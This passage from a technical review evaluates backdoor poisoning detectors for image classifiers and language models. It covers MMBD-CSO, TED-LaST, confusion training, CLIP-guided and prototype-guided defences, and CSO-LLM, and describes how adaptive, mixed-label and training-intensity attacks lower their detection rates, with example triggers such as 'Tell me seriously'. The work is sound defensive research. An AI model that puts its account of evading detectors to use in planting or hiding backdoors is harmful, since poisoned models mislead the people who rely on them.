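The first 25 images lower the score by 20 points without weakening the attack, which succeeded slightly more often with them (93.6%) than without (92.2%). With 150 images, the detector finds fewer than half of the backdoors, while the model still classifies 89% of patched cats as dogs.

Collateral damage hardly changes between the last two rows, yet the score drops by another 16 points. Some of this drop may be chance, because each score comes from only ten models. If the drop is real, the extra images must affect the detector in some way besides reducing leakage.

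The linear derivation offers a possible explanation, although Yang and colleagues do not extend it to mixed labels. It assumes that only the weight vector for "dog" contains an image with the trigger. With mixed labels, the weight vectors for "frog" and "ship" can also contain such images. The defender's clean images do not show the trigger, so making the search orthogonal to them does not remove the trigger.

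In the two-dimensional example, a patched ship is (−0.6, 0.8) + (1, 3) = (0.4, 3.8). If training adds 0.2 times this vector to the weights for "ship", they become (−2.92, 4.76). The classifier still labels the patched cat "dog", by 7 to 6.6. But the score for "ship" under orthogonality rises from 0 to 0.52, while "dog" stays at 2, so "dog" is no longer the only class with a positive score. Training on more patched ships could narrow the gap between the two scores.

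The penalty also does nothing to lift the limit that correct labels place on the trigger's margin, so MMBD-CSO inherits this weakness from MM-BD.

Some backdoors are hard for MMBD-CSO to find even without correctly labelled images. With one source class on CIFAR-10, it scored 20% on WaNet and 36% on Bpp, an attack that reduces the colour detail of the whole image. These two backdoors leaked to only 3.6% and 2.5% of images from unintended classes. Low leakage cannot fully explain the low scores, because MMBD-CSO scored 94% on the mixed-label pixel attack, which leaked to 4.3%.

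Detection also depends on how much of the training set is poisoned. On the all-to-one version of Bpp, MMBD-CSO scored 36% at a 1% poisoning rate and 88% at 10%.

### Scores under adaptive attacks

CSO relies on the assumption that a network represents a trigger differently from the intrinsic features of the target class. Yang and colleagues tested this with two attacks that only add data to the training set.

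Qi and colleagues' Adaptive-Blend attack adds a faint overlay to images and randomly gives each one either the target label or its correct label. MMBD-CSO detected 98% of these backdoors. The attack's success rate was 90.6%, compared with 76.5% in the original experiments. Yang and colleagues state that they followed the original settings but don't give the poisoning rate. Qi and colleagues had found that fewer correctly labelled images made the attack more successful, and that much more poison made it easier to detect. If either change accounts for the higher success rate, MMBD-CSO was tested on a less well-hidden attack than the one that defeated SPECTRE.

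Yang and colleagues designed the other attack, Adaptive-Blend-2, against CSO itself. The target class is "dog", and the trigger comes from a picture of a dog's face. Each poisoned image gets a different random piece of the face, and together the pieces cover all of it. The blend ratio sets how strongly the piece shows, from faint at 0.2 to nearly opaque at 0.8.

Yang and colleagues checked whether the trigger resembles the target class by measuring the average rectified cosine between triggered images and clean dog images, using the mask for "dog". The baseline is the same measure between clean dog images.

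| Blend ratio | Attack success (%) | Overlap of triggered images with dogs | Overlap of dogs with each other | MMBD-CSO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 88.3 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 90.4 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 97.2 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 98.8 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 99.9 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 96 |
| 0.7 | 100.0 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 96 |
| 0.8 | 100.0 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 90 |

At a ratio of 0.8, the network represents triggered images almost as it does images of dogs, and MMBD-CSO still finds nine out of ten backdoors. Yang and colleagues conclude that CSO is robust to adaptive attacks, but the scores support a narrower claim.

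At the two lowest ratios, the trigger barely breaks the assumption. Classes such as cats and dogs already share many features, so an overlap of 0.40 is hardly more than the 0.39 measured between source-class images without a trigger and the target class in models with an ordinary patch backdoor. At the highest ratios, the trigger does add real overlap, but the dog's face is also plainly visible, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

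Overlap is also a poor guide to how hard an attack is to detect. In the deepest layer that Yang and colleagues measured, Bpp had an overlap of 0.63, nearly the same as Adaptive-Blend-2 at its strongest, and MMBD-CSO scored 36% on Bpp. The two attacks were tested on different network designs and alter images in different ways. The poisoning rate may also have differed, but the paper does not give one for Adaptive-Blend-2.

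Plain MM-BD has no score on either attack, so we can't tell how much CSO contributed. MM-BD scored between 82% and 100% on all-to-one versions of the four basic triggers on CIFAR-10, so it may have done well on these attacks too.

### Attacks that control training

MMBD-CSO did much worse against two other attacks, in which the attacker runs the training. The Bypass attack, by Tan and Shokri, trains the backdoored model against a second network until that network can no longer distinguish the features of poisoned images from those of clean ones. Yang and colleagues applied it to ten models with an ordinary patch backdoor. MMBD-CSO detected 40% of them, and MM-BD detected none.

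DRUPE, which Tao and colleagues introduced in 2024, attacks an encoder, a network that turns images into features for classifiers to use. It spreads out the features of poisoned images and moves them into the range of clean ones. Yang and colleagues trained the encoder on CIFAR-10 and built traffic-sign classifiers on top of it. MMBD-CSO scored 60% on these classifiers, and MM-BD scored 4%.

The patch attack with all nine other classes as sources is a rough baseline for the Bypass attack. MMBD-CSO scored 92% on it and MM-BD 82%, so disguising the features seems to lower MMBD-CSO's score by about 50 points. CSO clearly helps in both tests, since MM-BD detects almost nothing in either. But the paper does not report how often the triggers still worked after the extra training that disguises the features.

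### Why the adaptive test was the easier one

| Attack on the detector | Attacker controls | MM-BD (%) | MMBD-CSO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, dirty labels | data | 66 | 96 |
| Patch, mixed labels, clean rate 0.1% | data | 40 | 70 |
| Patch, mixed labels, clean rate 0.3% | data | – | 46 |
| Adaptive-Blend | data | – | 98 |
| Adaptive-Blend-2 | data | – | 90–100 |
| DRUPE | training | 4 | 60 |
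| Bypass | training | 0 | 40 |

Among the attacks that only add data, the two called adaptive were the easiest for MMBD-CSO to detect. Mixed-label poisoning, which Yang and colleagues did not design against any particular detector, was much harder to detect. An attack is adaptive because of what the attacker knows, and that knowledge helps only if the attacker uses it well.

Adaptive-Blend hides poisoned images from detectors that cluster the training data, but MMBD-CSO does not use that data. Adaptive-Blend also draws source images from every class except the target, and MM-BD's margin for "dog" is most likely to stand out in such attacks. Mixed labels, by contrast, tend to reduce that margin.

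Adaptive-Blend-2 targets an assumption behind CSO but not MM-BD's own assumption, which is that the network overfits to a pattern that recurs in the poisoned images. All the pieces of the trigger come from one picture of one dog, so the network can still learn that face as a pattern separate from the features of dogs in general. The defender's ten clean images show different dogs, so a penalty based on them would not necessarily cover every feature of the face. The penalty also does not rule out overlap, so an input that resembles a dog can still score highest if its margin is large enough.

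Neither attack is optimized against the detector's score. For Adaptive-Blend-2, Yang and colleagues chose a trigger that should overlap with the target class and varied only how strongly it showed. They did not search for triggers or poisoned images that would reduce the margin MMBD-CSO finds. The Bypass attack, however, adjusts the network's features directly, and the score fell to 40%.

Narcissus, a clean-label attack, lies in between. It computes a change to training images that moves their internal features towards a chosen target. MMBD-CSO scored 56% on it, which suggests that an attacker can do considerably better with a computed trigger than with pieces of a photograph, even without controlling training.

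The two kinds of test also differ in too many other ways for a strict ranking. The mixed-label patch attack used one source class and the lowest dirty rate at which the backdoor still worked well, but the dirty rates for both Adaptive-Blend attacks are unknown. A fairer comparison would use the same number of source classes and mislabelled images in both tests and include MM-BD.

Yang and colleagues did not combine mixed labels with an adaptive trigger, and no other published test of MMBD-CSO seems to have done so. In the linear example, a trigger that resembles dogs would reduce the score for "dog", and correctly labelled images would raise the scores of the other classes, so both would narrow the gap between them.

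### Later work on the method

The ICML 2026 abstract is the same as the 2025 paper's, and neither it nor the accompanying lay summary contains new results on mixed labels or adaptive attacks. In the abstract, Yang and colleagues still describe their results on adaptive attacks as "promising".

In June 2026 the same team applied CSO to a different kind of poisoning in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026). The attacker takes images of a class that the model has no label for and labels them as one of the known classes. For example, a classifier with no "airplane" class might learn to label airplanes as ships. The attack has no trigger. The detector penalises overlap with all the known classes at once while searching for an input that the network classifies confidently even though it resembles none of them.

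Yang and colleagues scored the detectors by area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The new detector reached 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on a ten-class subset of TinyImageNet, compared with 0.58 and 0.60 for MM-BD. The orthogonality idea evidently helps beyond ordinary backdoors. But the paper has no mixed-label or adaptive test, so it doesn't change the comparison between the two.

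Another paper from June 2026, *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), does bear on the adaptive results. It adapts the method to language models that classify text, and describes the method's earlier success against triggers with target-class features as "somewhat surprisingly" good. Li, Yang and colleagues repeated that test on models that sort reviews into positive and negative, with the word "magnificent" as the trigger for "positive". One of their two detectors found the backdoor in eight of ten models, and the other found it in all ten. When the trigger was "fabulous magnificent", both detectors missed the backdoor in all ten models.

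## Detectors redesigned after adaptive attacks

Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch became common tests for new detectors after 2022. A later detector that catches them has fixed a known weakness, but the fix introduces new assumptions that these attacks barely test. Testing those assumptions requires an attack designed for the new detector.

### How TED follows an image through a network

Topological evolution dynamics (TED), a 2024 detector, checks each image as it reaches a trained model. Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), several of whom helped develop TED, explain in *TED-LaST* how adaptive attacks weaken the original detector and present a repaired version.

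The defender needs the model and some clean images, 200 per class in the experiments. Suppose the model labels a new image x as a dog. At each layer, TED sorts the clean images by how close their activations are to those of x, and records how far down the list the first dog appears. For a network with N layers this gives

TED(x) = [ K₁(x), K₂(x), …, K_N(x) ],

where K_l(x) is the rank of the nearest dog at layer l.

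In a hypothetical example with four layers, an image of a real dog gives the list [4, 2, 1, 1]. A patched image of a cat that the model labels "dog" gives [40, 25, 6, 1], because the early layers still place it among other cats. TED trains an outlier detector on the lists from clean images and flags any new image whose list is abnormal.

### Laundry, slow release and target mapping

Mo and colleagues sort the data-poisoning tricks in adaptive attacks into three categories. "Laundry" samples are images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. These include TaCT's cover images, the extra images in mixed-label poisoning and the regularization samples in Adaptive-Blend. Slow release means training on a partial or faint trigger and using the full one at test time. In target mapping, a single trigger leads to several target classes, depending on the source class or how strongly the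 trigger shows. For example, the same patch might make the model classify cats as dogs and frogs as ships.

TED had already done well against an attack that used laundry alone. Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch combine laundry with slow release, and Mo and colleagues attribute TED's poorer performance against them to two weaknesses. First, TED trains a single outlier detector on clean images from every class, so it accepts a broad range of lists as normal. A list that would be odd for a dog can pass because it is normal for a ship. Second, TED gives every layer the same weight, so if a triggered image differs only slightly from real dogs, ordinary variation in uninformative layers can hide the difference.

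### What TED-LaST changes

The first repair, label-supervised tracking, trains a separate outlier detector for each class. TED-LaST compares an image that the model labels "dog" only with clean images that the model also labels "dog". To justify this, Mo and colleagues measure how much an image's rank changes on its way through the network:

CTD(x) = |K₂(x) − K₁(x)| + |K₃(x) − K₂(x)| + … + |K_N(x) − K_{N−1}(x)|.

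This cumulative topological distance is 3 for the dog in the example and 39 for the patched cat. In the experiments, triggered images consistently had larger distances than clean images of the target class. The detector worked best when it learned from the predicted class alone, and adding a single unrelated class caused the largest drop in performance.

The second repair gives the layers different weights. For each layer, TED-LaST links every clean image to its nearest neighbours and calculates how well the links separate one class from all the others. The measure is modularity, which is the share of links that stay within a group minus the share expected if the links were random. If Q_l is the modularity of layer l for the class "dog", the layer's weight is

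w_l = (Q_l − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min).

TED-LaST gives a weight of 1 to the layer that separates dogs most clearly and 0 to the layer that separates them least. It multiplies each rank by its layer's weight before passing the list to the outlier detector. This helped most with the triggered images whose ranks changed least, which are the hardest to detect.

Mo and colleagues tested both versions on 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean images per attack, with the threshold set to flag about 5% of clean images. They report precision, the share of flagged images that carry the trigger, and the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of triggered images caught. The first column of results below is calculated from those two figures. TED's result is listed before TED-LaST's.

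| Dataset and attack | Triggered images caught (%) | F1 score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Blend | 57 → 93 | 69.4 → 93.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Patch | 70 → 91 | 79.3 → 92.9 |
| GTSRB, Adaptive-Blend | 96 → 97 | 95.4 → 96.7 |
| GTSRB, Adaptive-Patch | 45 → 100 | 60.1 → 98.0 |

The repair clearly works against the attacks that prompted it, except on the GTSRB version of Adaptive-Blend, where TED needed little repair. The "35%" and "63%" gains that Mo and colleagues highlight are relative increases in F1, equal to 24 and 38 percentage points.

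The high F1 scores also depend on a test set in which half the images carry the trigger. If one image in 1,000 carried it, a detector that flags 5% of clean images would raise about 50 false alarms for every triggered image it caught.

### Whether TED-LaST faced a new attack

Mo and colleagues also designed "enhanced" adaptive attacks that add target mapping to laundry and slow release. The next table gives F1 scores on CIFAR-10 for every combination of the three tricks, again listing TED's score before TED-LaST's.

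| Other tricks | Single target class | Target depends on source class | Target depends on source class and trigger strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1 → 98.0 | 93.9 → 95.5 | 90.7 → 92.8 |
| Laundry | 88.2 → 90.3 | 83.3 → 94.6 | 86.5 → 89.9 |
| Slow release | 97.4 → 99.5 | 75.3 → 88.0 | 58.7 → 85.6 |
| Laundry and slow release | 92.2 → 97.8 | 67.1 → 91.0 | 76.4 → 87.9 |

TED-LaST scores higher than TED in all twelve cases. Combining more evasion techniques does not reliably make an attack harder to detect. Both detectors score lowest against slow release with the more complex target mapping, and adding laundry (correctly labelled images with the trigger) to that attack raises TED's score by almost 18 points. With a single target class, laundry alone lowers TED-LaST's score by about 8 points, so it still weakens that detector somewhat. The scores have no measure of spread, so small differences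 may be due to chance.

On GTSRB, the original TED scored at least 95% against all twelve combinations, so the enhanced attacks were a much easier test there than Adaptive-Patch, which had reduced TED's score to 60%. On ImageNet100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, TED-LaST scored between 87% and 98%. There is no TED score for comparison, so these results don't show how much the repairs helped.

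The enhanced attacks combine tricks from earlier work in new ways, but none targets the class-by-class detectors or the layer weights. An attack built for TED-LaST might use a source class that the network already represents much like dogs, so that the patched images follow a path typical of a dog. It might also try to confine the remaining differences to layers with weights near zero. The experiments do not test whether an attacker who only contributes data could achieve this.

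### Confusion training

An earlier response to adaptive attacks changed how the defender trains the network. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, note that most detectors train a model on the suspect data in the usual way and then look for traces of poisoning. An attacker who expects this can suppress the traces. But after the attacker hands over the data, the defender alone controls it and can train a model solely to expose the poison.

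Their method, confusion training, starts from a model trained on the suspect dataset and needs a small set of clean images, for which the defender doesn't need correct labels. Training then continues on two kinds of batch. One comes from the suspect dataset, and the other consists of the clean images with random wrong labels, which change at every step so that the network cannot memorise them. The loss is

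[ L(suspect batch) + (λ − 1) L(mislabelled clean batch) ] / λ,

where L is the usual classification loss and a large λ gives most of the weight to the wrong labels.

The wrong labels keep the network from learning that snouts and ears mean "dog". They do not interfere with the rule that the patch means "dog", because none of the clean images carry the patch. At the end of training, the network misclassifies most real dogs but still classifies patched cats as "dog". The detector flags the images whose given label matches the network's prediction. In practice it repeats the process several times, each time dropping the images that the network fits worst, so the poisoned share of the remaining images grows.

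Qi and colleagues tested confusion training on the three attacks designed to defeat clustering. The table gives the percentage of poisoned images that each detector found, averaged over three runs, and the percentage of clean images that confusion training flagged by mistake.

| Dataset and attack | SCAn | SPECTRE | Confusion training | Clean images flagged by confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
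| CIFAR-10, TaCT | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Patch | 0 | 77.8 | 96.0 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Blend | 0 | 90.2 | 96.2 | 3.5 |
| GTSRB, TaCT | 100 | 0 | 98.5 | 2.4 |
| GTSRB, Adaptive-Patch | 0 | 0 | 94.2 | 2.6 |
| GTSRB, Adaptive-Blend | 0 | 0 | 98.3 | 1.6 |

Confusion training is the only one of the three that works in every row. It needs a modest amount of clean data, though 3.5% of CIFAR-10 is still about 1,750 images.

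SPECTRE did surprisingly well on CIFAR-10 in the tests of confusion training. In the earlier experiments that introduced Adaptive-Patch and Adaptive-Blend, it removed none of Adaptive-Patch's poison and 7% of Adaptive-Blend's. Those experiments used a small network with 270,000 weights, whereas the tests of confusion training used a standard ResNet-18 with 11.2 million. Qi and colleagues found that Adaptive-Blend's poisoned images separate much more clearly in the larger network, so part of the apparent improvement against these attacks may come from the change of network rather than a better detector. SCAn's score on TaCT fell from 100% in the earlier experiments to zero in the later tests, which suggests that a detector's score on the same attack can depend heavily on the set-up.

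These attacks are reused rather than designed for confusion training, which does not rely on the separation they suppress. Qi and colleagues discuss attacks on confusion training separately.

Confusion training also depends on how many clean images the defender has. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Guo, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that it works well with 2,000. With only 100, and Adaptive-Blend at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, it flagged 64% of the poisoned images and 69% of the clean ones, which is worse than flagging images at random.

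### Attacks on the CLIP-guided defence

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, brought in a second model as an outside check. CLIP is a public model trained to match images with text, and it can classify pictures without any training on the dataset in question. For each training image x with label y, the defence computes two scores:

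CLIP score = −log p_CLIP(y | x)

model score = −log p_model(y | x).

Here p is the probability that each model gives to the label. The second model is the suspect model after five passes through the training data. A high CLIP score means the picture doesn't fit its label, as with a cat labelled "dog". A very low model score means the suspect model is unusually sure of the label, possibly because it has learned a trigger. The defence flags images in the top tenth by CLIP score or the bottom tenth by model score. It then retrains the model to unlearn the flagged images, using CLIP's predictions as a guide. Across eleven ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average attack success rate from 97.2% to 0.2%.

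For the adaptive tests, Xu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the defence and can see the whole training set but cannot control training. They adapted two published attacks, one for each score. The first combines the trigger from SIG, a clean-label attack, with ideas from Adaptive-Blend to keep the suspect model from becoming too confident about the poisoned images. The second, the feature-mixing attack, combines features from two classes in one image and labels it as a third class, which is meant to confuse CLIP.

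| Attack | Score it targets | Attack success without defence (%) | Attack success after defence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIG, half of the trigger hidden at random | model | 100.0 | 1.0 |
| SIG, trigger at half opacity | model | 91.1 | 1.7 |
| SIG, both changes | model | 95.9 | 2.4 |
| Feature mixing, one-to-one | CLIP | 85.0 | 0.3 |
| Feature mixing, all-to-one | CLIP | 77.7 | 1.2 |

The SIG attacks got many poisoned images past the model score. According to Xu and colleagues, these images carried only weak traces of the trigger, and the defence caught most of the images with strong traces, which was enough to remove the backdoor.

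Feature mixing was a much weaker test of the CLIP score. CLIP may not reliably classify a mixed picture as a cat or a frog, but the picture doesn't resemble a dog, so the label "dog" still gets a high score. A stronger test would use poisoned images that CLIP classifies as dogs. Since CLIP is public, an attacker could check this before adding the images to the dataset.

In another experiment by Xu and colleagues, the assumption about CLIP did fail. CLIP classified only 13.4% of images correctly on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and the Bpp attack still succeeded 100% of the time after the defence. The defence did reduce the success rates of two other attacks on SVHN to below 10%, because the suspect model's own score was enough to detect them.

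The model-inspection detector BARBIE also faced attacks on its central assumption, which is that a triggered representation dominates a model's output (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025). The detector mixes the representations of two classes and measures how much of one is needed to change the prediction. It reconstructs these representations from the model, so the defender needs no images. Two adaptive attacks, the Similar and the Diverse Latent Representation Attack, manipulate the representations that this measurement depends on. In the slides for their conference talk, Zhang and colleagues state that BARBIE resists both attacks but give no detection rates, so it is unclear how much the attacks reduce detection, if at all.

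### An optimised attack on prototype-guided learning

Guo and colleagues' defence, prototype-guided learning, tries to train a clean model directly from poisoned data. The defender averages the representations of ten clean images per class to get a prototype for each class. One part of the defence assigns each training image to the nearest prototype, with a correction that keeps the classes roughly equal in size, and trains only on images whose given label matches the assigned class. The other part weights each image between −1 and 1 according to its distance from the clean images of its labelled class, and the network unlearns images with negative weights.

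Correctly labelled images with the trigger help the first part because they slow the learning of the backdoor. Early in training, the network still places patched cat images near the "cat" prototype, and the defence rejects the ones labelled "dog". Against Adaptive-Blend at a 0.3% poisoning rate, this check alone caught 95% of the poisoned images. Against an ordinary patch attack at the same rate, it caught 5%, because the network had learned the patch too early. The weights alone caught 7% against Adaptive-Blend and 99% against the patch. Together, the two parts caught 86% and 100%, respectively.

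The same delay defeats several older defences, which rely on a network learning poisoned images before clean ones. Two of them, ABL and PIPD, caught 95% of the poisoned images in a patch attack at a 5% poisoning rate but none in Adaptive-Blend. Correctly labelled images with the trigger can therefore hide a backdoor or help expose it, depending on the assumptions behind the defence.

Guo and colleagues then attacked their own defence. Their attacker knows the algorithm, the training data and the network design, though the defence was meant for attackers without this knowledge. The attack targets both parts of the defence. It uses clean labels, so the prototype check has nothing to reject, and it tries to keep the poisoned images close to clean ones in the network's representation so that their weights stay positive.

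A first attempt added correctly labelled, triggered images from other classes to a known clean-label attack. At a poisoning rate of 5%, this reduced the attack's success rate from 99% to 2%, leaving almost no backdoor for the defence to detect.

The second attempt was a fully purpose-built attack. A second network generates the trigger, and the attacker optimises it in a loop. In each round, the attacker trains a model with prototype-guided learning on data that contains the current trigger, then adjusts the generator so that triggered images of any class move closer to the average representation of the target class. The attack succeeded, but Guo and colleagues also tested the finished trigger on models trained without any poisoned data.

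| Training method | Attack success, clean training data (%) | Attack success, 5% poisoned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63 | 71 |
| Prototype-guided | 64 | 66 |

The trigger fools a prototype-guided model 66% of the time after poisoning and 64% without it. Nearly all of its effect comes from the altered image itself, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the attack is closer to an adversarial example than to a backdoor. This happens because the trigger is optimised to push images towards the target class, with no penalty for also working on clean models. The defence leaves users exposed to this trigger, but the result provides little evidence about whether a real backdoor could survive prototype-guided training.

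The 66% would have looked like a successful backdoor without the clean-data column. The same check could help interpret MMBD-CSO's 56% score on Narcissus, another attack with a computed trigger. Guo and colleagues say Narcissus relies on triggers that transfer between models. If its trigger also works on clean models, some of the models MMBD-CSO missed may have had little backdoor to detect.

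## Tests of detectors for language models

Attackers can poison a language model in much the same way as an image classifier. If the training data contain negative film reviews with the phrase "Tell me seriously" and the label "positive", the model can learn to classify any review with that phrase as positive.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Neural Cleanse can darken a pixel slightly and check whether the network's output moves towards "dog", but a detector for text has to replace one token with another. Li and colleagues, who adapted class subspace orthogonalization to text, note that a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows over three quadrillion triggers of three tokens. A detector can instead search among embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Embeddings can change in small steps, but the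 search may end at a list that matches no real token.

Words that naturally suit the target class can also cause false alarms. Adding "magnificent" to a negative review pushes even an unpoisoned classifier towards "positive". *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) argues that the model isn't really wrong to respond this way, so a detector should exclude such words, but choosing these words is hard. Li and colleagues poisoned a small review classifier with "Tell me seriously" and ranked about 30,000 tokens by how strongly each one pushed negative reviews towards "positive". "Effective" came first and "seriously" came 830th. Given "seriously" alone, the model assigned "positive" a probability of at least 98%, so a blacklist based on this probability would probably have removed part of the real trigger.

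### Changing only the intensity of training

In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) lowered detection rates by varying how intensely the model learned from the poisoned examples, without changing the trigger or the examples' labels. This intensity depends on the poisoning rate, the learning rate (which controls how much each training step changes the weights) and the number of epochs, or passes through the training data.

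The main experiments used the language model RoBERTa-Base to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (the SST-2 dataset) and to recognise hate speech (the HSOL dataset). The triggers were a rare word, an ordinary sentence and an unusual sentence structure.

Two of the three detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for text that makes the model assign clean examples to the target class. The third, Meta Classifier, learns to recognise backdoors from weight statistics of 100 models trained by the defender, half of them with backdoors. On a standard set of 140 sentiment models, PICCOLO found 81% of the backdoors and the other two each found 69%.

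Moderate training used a poisoning rate of 3% and stopped once the attack succeeded 70% of the time. Conservative training stopped at the same point but used a poisoning rate of 0.5% and half the learning rate. Aggressive training kept the 3% rate, raised the learning rate fivefold and ran for 200 epochs. The table gives the percentage of backdoored models that each detector found, averaged over the three triggers.

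| Dataset and detector | Moderate | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSOL, DBS | 90 | 57 | 43 |
| HSOL, PICCOLO | 62 | 40 | 53 |
| HSOL, Meta Classifier | 100 | 82 | 0 |
| SST-2, DBS | 60 | 37 | 24 |
| SST-2, PICCOLO | 2 | 0 | 31 |
| SST-2, Meta Classifier | 50 | 73 | 33 |

Conservative and aggressive training each made detection harder in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In some of the others they made it easier. For example, PICCOLO detected almost none of the moderately trained backdoors on SST-2 but nearly a third of the aggressively trained ones.

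Yan and colleagues attribute the failures to how closely the model fits the poisoned data. After conservative training, the fit is so loose that a detector may not recognise the true trigger even if its search finds it. After aggressive training, the model responds only to the exact trigger, so a gradient-based search gets no guidance from triggers that are almost right. This resembles the misleading gradients that Athalye and colleagues found in defences against adversarial examples. Aggressive training also moves the weights far from those of the models used to train Meta Classifier.

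Weaker backdoors may explain part of the drop under conservative training, where attack success ranged from 74% to 91%, compared with 75% to 98% under moderate training. They can't explain the drop under aggressive training, where five of the six attacks succeeded every time. Yan and colleagues also tested Meta Classifier on review classifiers built from Llama 3.2 1B, a newer generative model. Meta Classifier's score fell from 77% to 17% with conservative training and 7% with aggressive training, though every attack succeeded over 90% of the time. These experiments used only backdoored models, so they don't measure false-alarm rates.

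Conservative training works partly for reasons other than its lower poisoning rate. In a clean-label version of the test on HSOL, Yan and colleagues kept the poisoning rate at 10% throughout, and DBS's detection rate still fell from 70% to 30% with conservative training and to zero with aggressive training.

The training-intensity test measures whether a detector depends on the usual training settings, so it can leave the labels and the trigger unchanged, unlike mixed-label poisoning and most adaptive attacks. But the attacker needs more control, because someone who only contributes data can lower the poisoning rate but can't choose the learning rate or the number of epochs. Yan and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who trains and releases the model.

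They suggest training and calibrating detectors on backdoored models with more varied settings. Later work has repeated only parts of the test. Li and colleagues compared two poisoning rates in four of their eight combinations of model and dataset, and their better detector found 89% of the backdoors at the lower rate and 97% at the higher one. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests its detector for individual inputs after 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 training examples. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) tried a quarter of the usual learning rate and twice the usual rate, and the detector succeeded on both models at each setting. None of these tests repeats the long training at a high learning rate that defeated Meta Classifier.

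### Class subspace orthogonalization for text classifiers

CSO-LLM, the detector of Li and colleagues, treats a language model as a classifier with a fixed list of one-token answers. For each class t, it looks for a phrase z that minimises

J_t(z) = M_t(z) + λC_t(z)

when added to clean texts from the other classes. M_t(z) is the average of p(s | x, z) − p(t | x, z), where x is a clean text, s is its correct class and p is the probability the model gives to an answer. It is low if the phrase moves the texts into class t. The penalty is

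C_t(z) = average of cos( a(x, z) − a(x), a(x′) − a(x) ),

where a is the model's internal features and x′ is a clean text of class t. The first difference is the change that the phrase causes, and the second is the direction from, say, a negative review to a positive one. "Magnificent" shifts the features in that direction and so receives a penalty. In the film-review example, the penalty moved "seriously" from 830th place to second and "Effective" from first to 2,354th.

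The image version counts a negative cosine as zero, but the text version's formula favors phrases that move the features away from the target class. The phrase "Tell me seriously" moves them slightly away. The text version therefore depends even more on the trigger being unlike the target class.

CSO-LLM builds a candidate trigger phrase one token at a time, using either real tokens or embeddings. Only the token search recovers the trigger's wording, but it took about 23 hours per model in a timing test on one graphics processor, compared with 20 minutes for the embedding search. The detector uses MM-BD's outlier test when there are seven classes, and raises an alarm if the margin exceeds 0.9 when there are two. Li and colleagues support this threshold with clean and poisoned models from one of their own test settings, so the two-class scores may be somewhat optimistic.

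The experiments tested four language models on SST-2 and on questions from seven Yahoo! Answers topics, with "Tell me seriously" and the rare token "mb" as triggers. The next table combines all the main results, which cover 480 backdoored and 80 clean models. A detection counts only if the detector identifies the correct target class.

| Detector | Dirty-label backdoors found (%) | Clean-label backdoors found (%) | Clean models flagged (%) |
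|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, token search | 96 | 90 | 6 |
| CSO-LLM, embedding search | 88 | 83 | 12.5 |
| Token search without the penalty | 4 | 2 | 95 |
| PICCOLO | 53 | 47 | 10 |

The penalty accounts for almost all of the difference, because without it natural sentiment words dominate the search. PICCOLO's average combines very different results, since it found 70% of the backdoors on SST-2 and 22% on Yahoo.

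Li and colleagues tested dirty-label and clean-label attacks separately but did not test a mixed-label attack. The form of mixed-label attack used for images needs a class that is neither source nor target, and SST-2 has only two classes. The Yahoo dataset has enough classes, but the attacks on it used every class except the target, "politics", as a source. A mixed-label attack might add the trigger to both health and sports questions but relabel only the health questions as "politics".

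Both versions of CSO-LLM missed the "fabulous magnificent" trigger in the adaptive test, but Li and colleagues argue that this attack is easier to notice in other ways. Other positive words also activated the backdoor, with a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% in models poisoned with "Tell me seriously". ONION, a filter that removes out-of-place words from inputs, removed both trigger words and lowered clean accuracy by only 4%, but it misses "Tell me seriously". An attacker could try to evade both defences with a phrase that suits the target class and reads naturally in the text, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

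### Models that write free text

A chatbot has no fixed list of classes. An attacker may want it to produce a particular sentence, refuse a request or write insecure code in whatever form fits the prompt. A detector therefore can't compute one number per class and look for an outlier. Li and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

BAIT, a backdoor detector for language models, assumes that the attacker wants the model to produce one fixed sequence of words. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), BAIT gives the model clean prompts followed by each possible first token of an answer, and flags the model if it keeps completing the same sequence whatever the prompt. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) cites an average area under the ROC curve of 0.98 for BAIT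 on 153 models, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods.

Predictable output also helps ConfGuard, which checks a model while it is in use. *LoRAScan* (2026) reports that ConfGuard does well on backdoors that cause refusals, which tend to use stock phrases, but poorly on those that cause negative sentiment or compliance with harmful requests.

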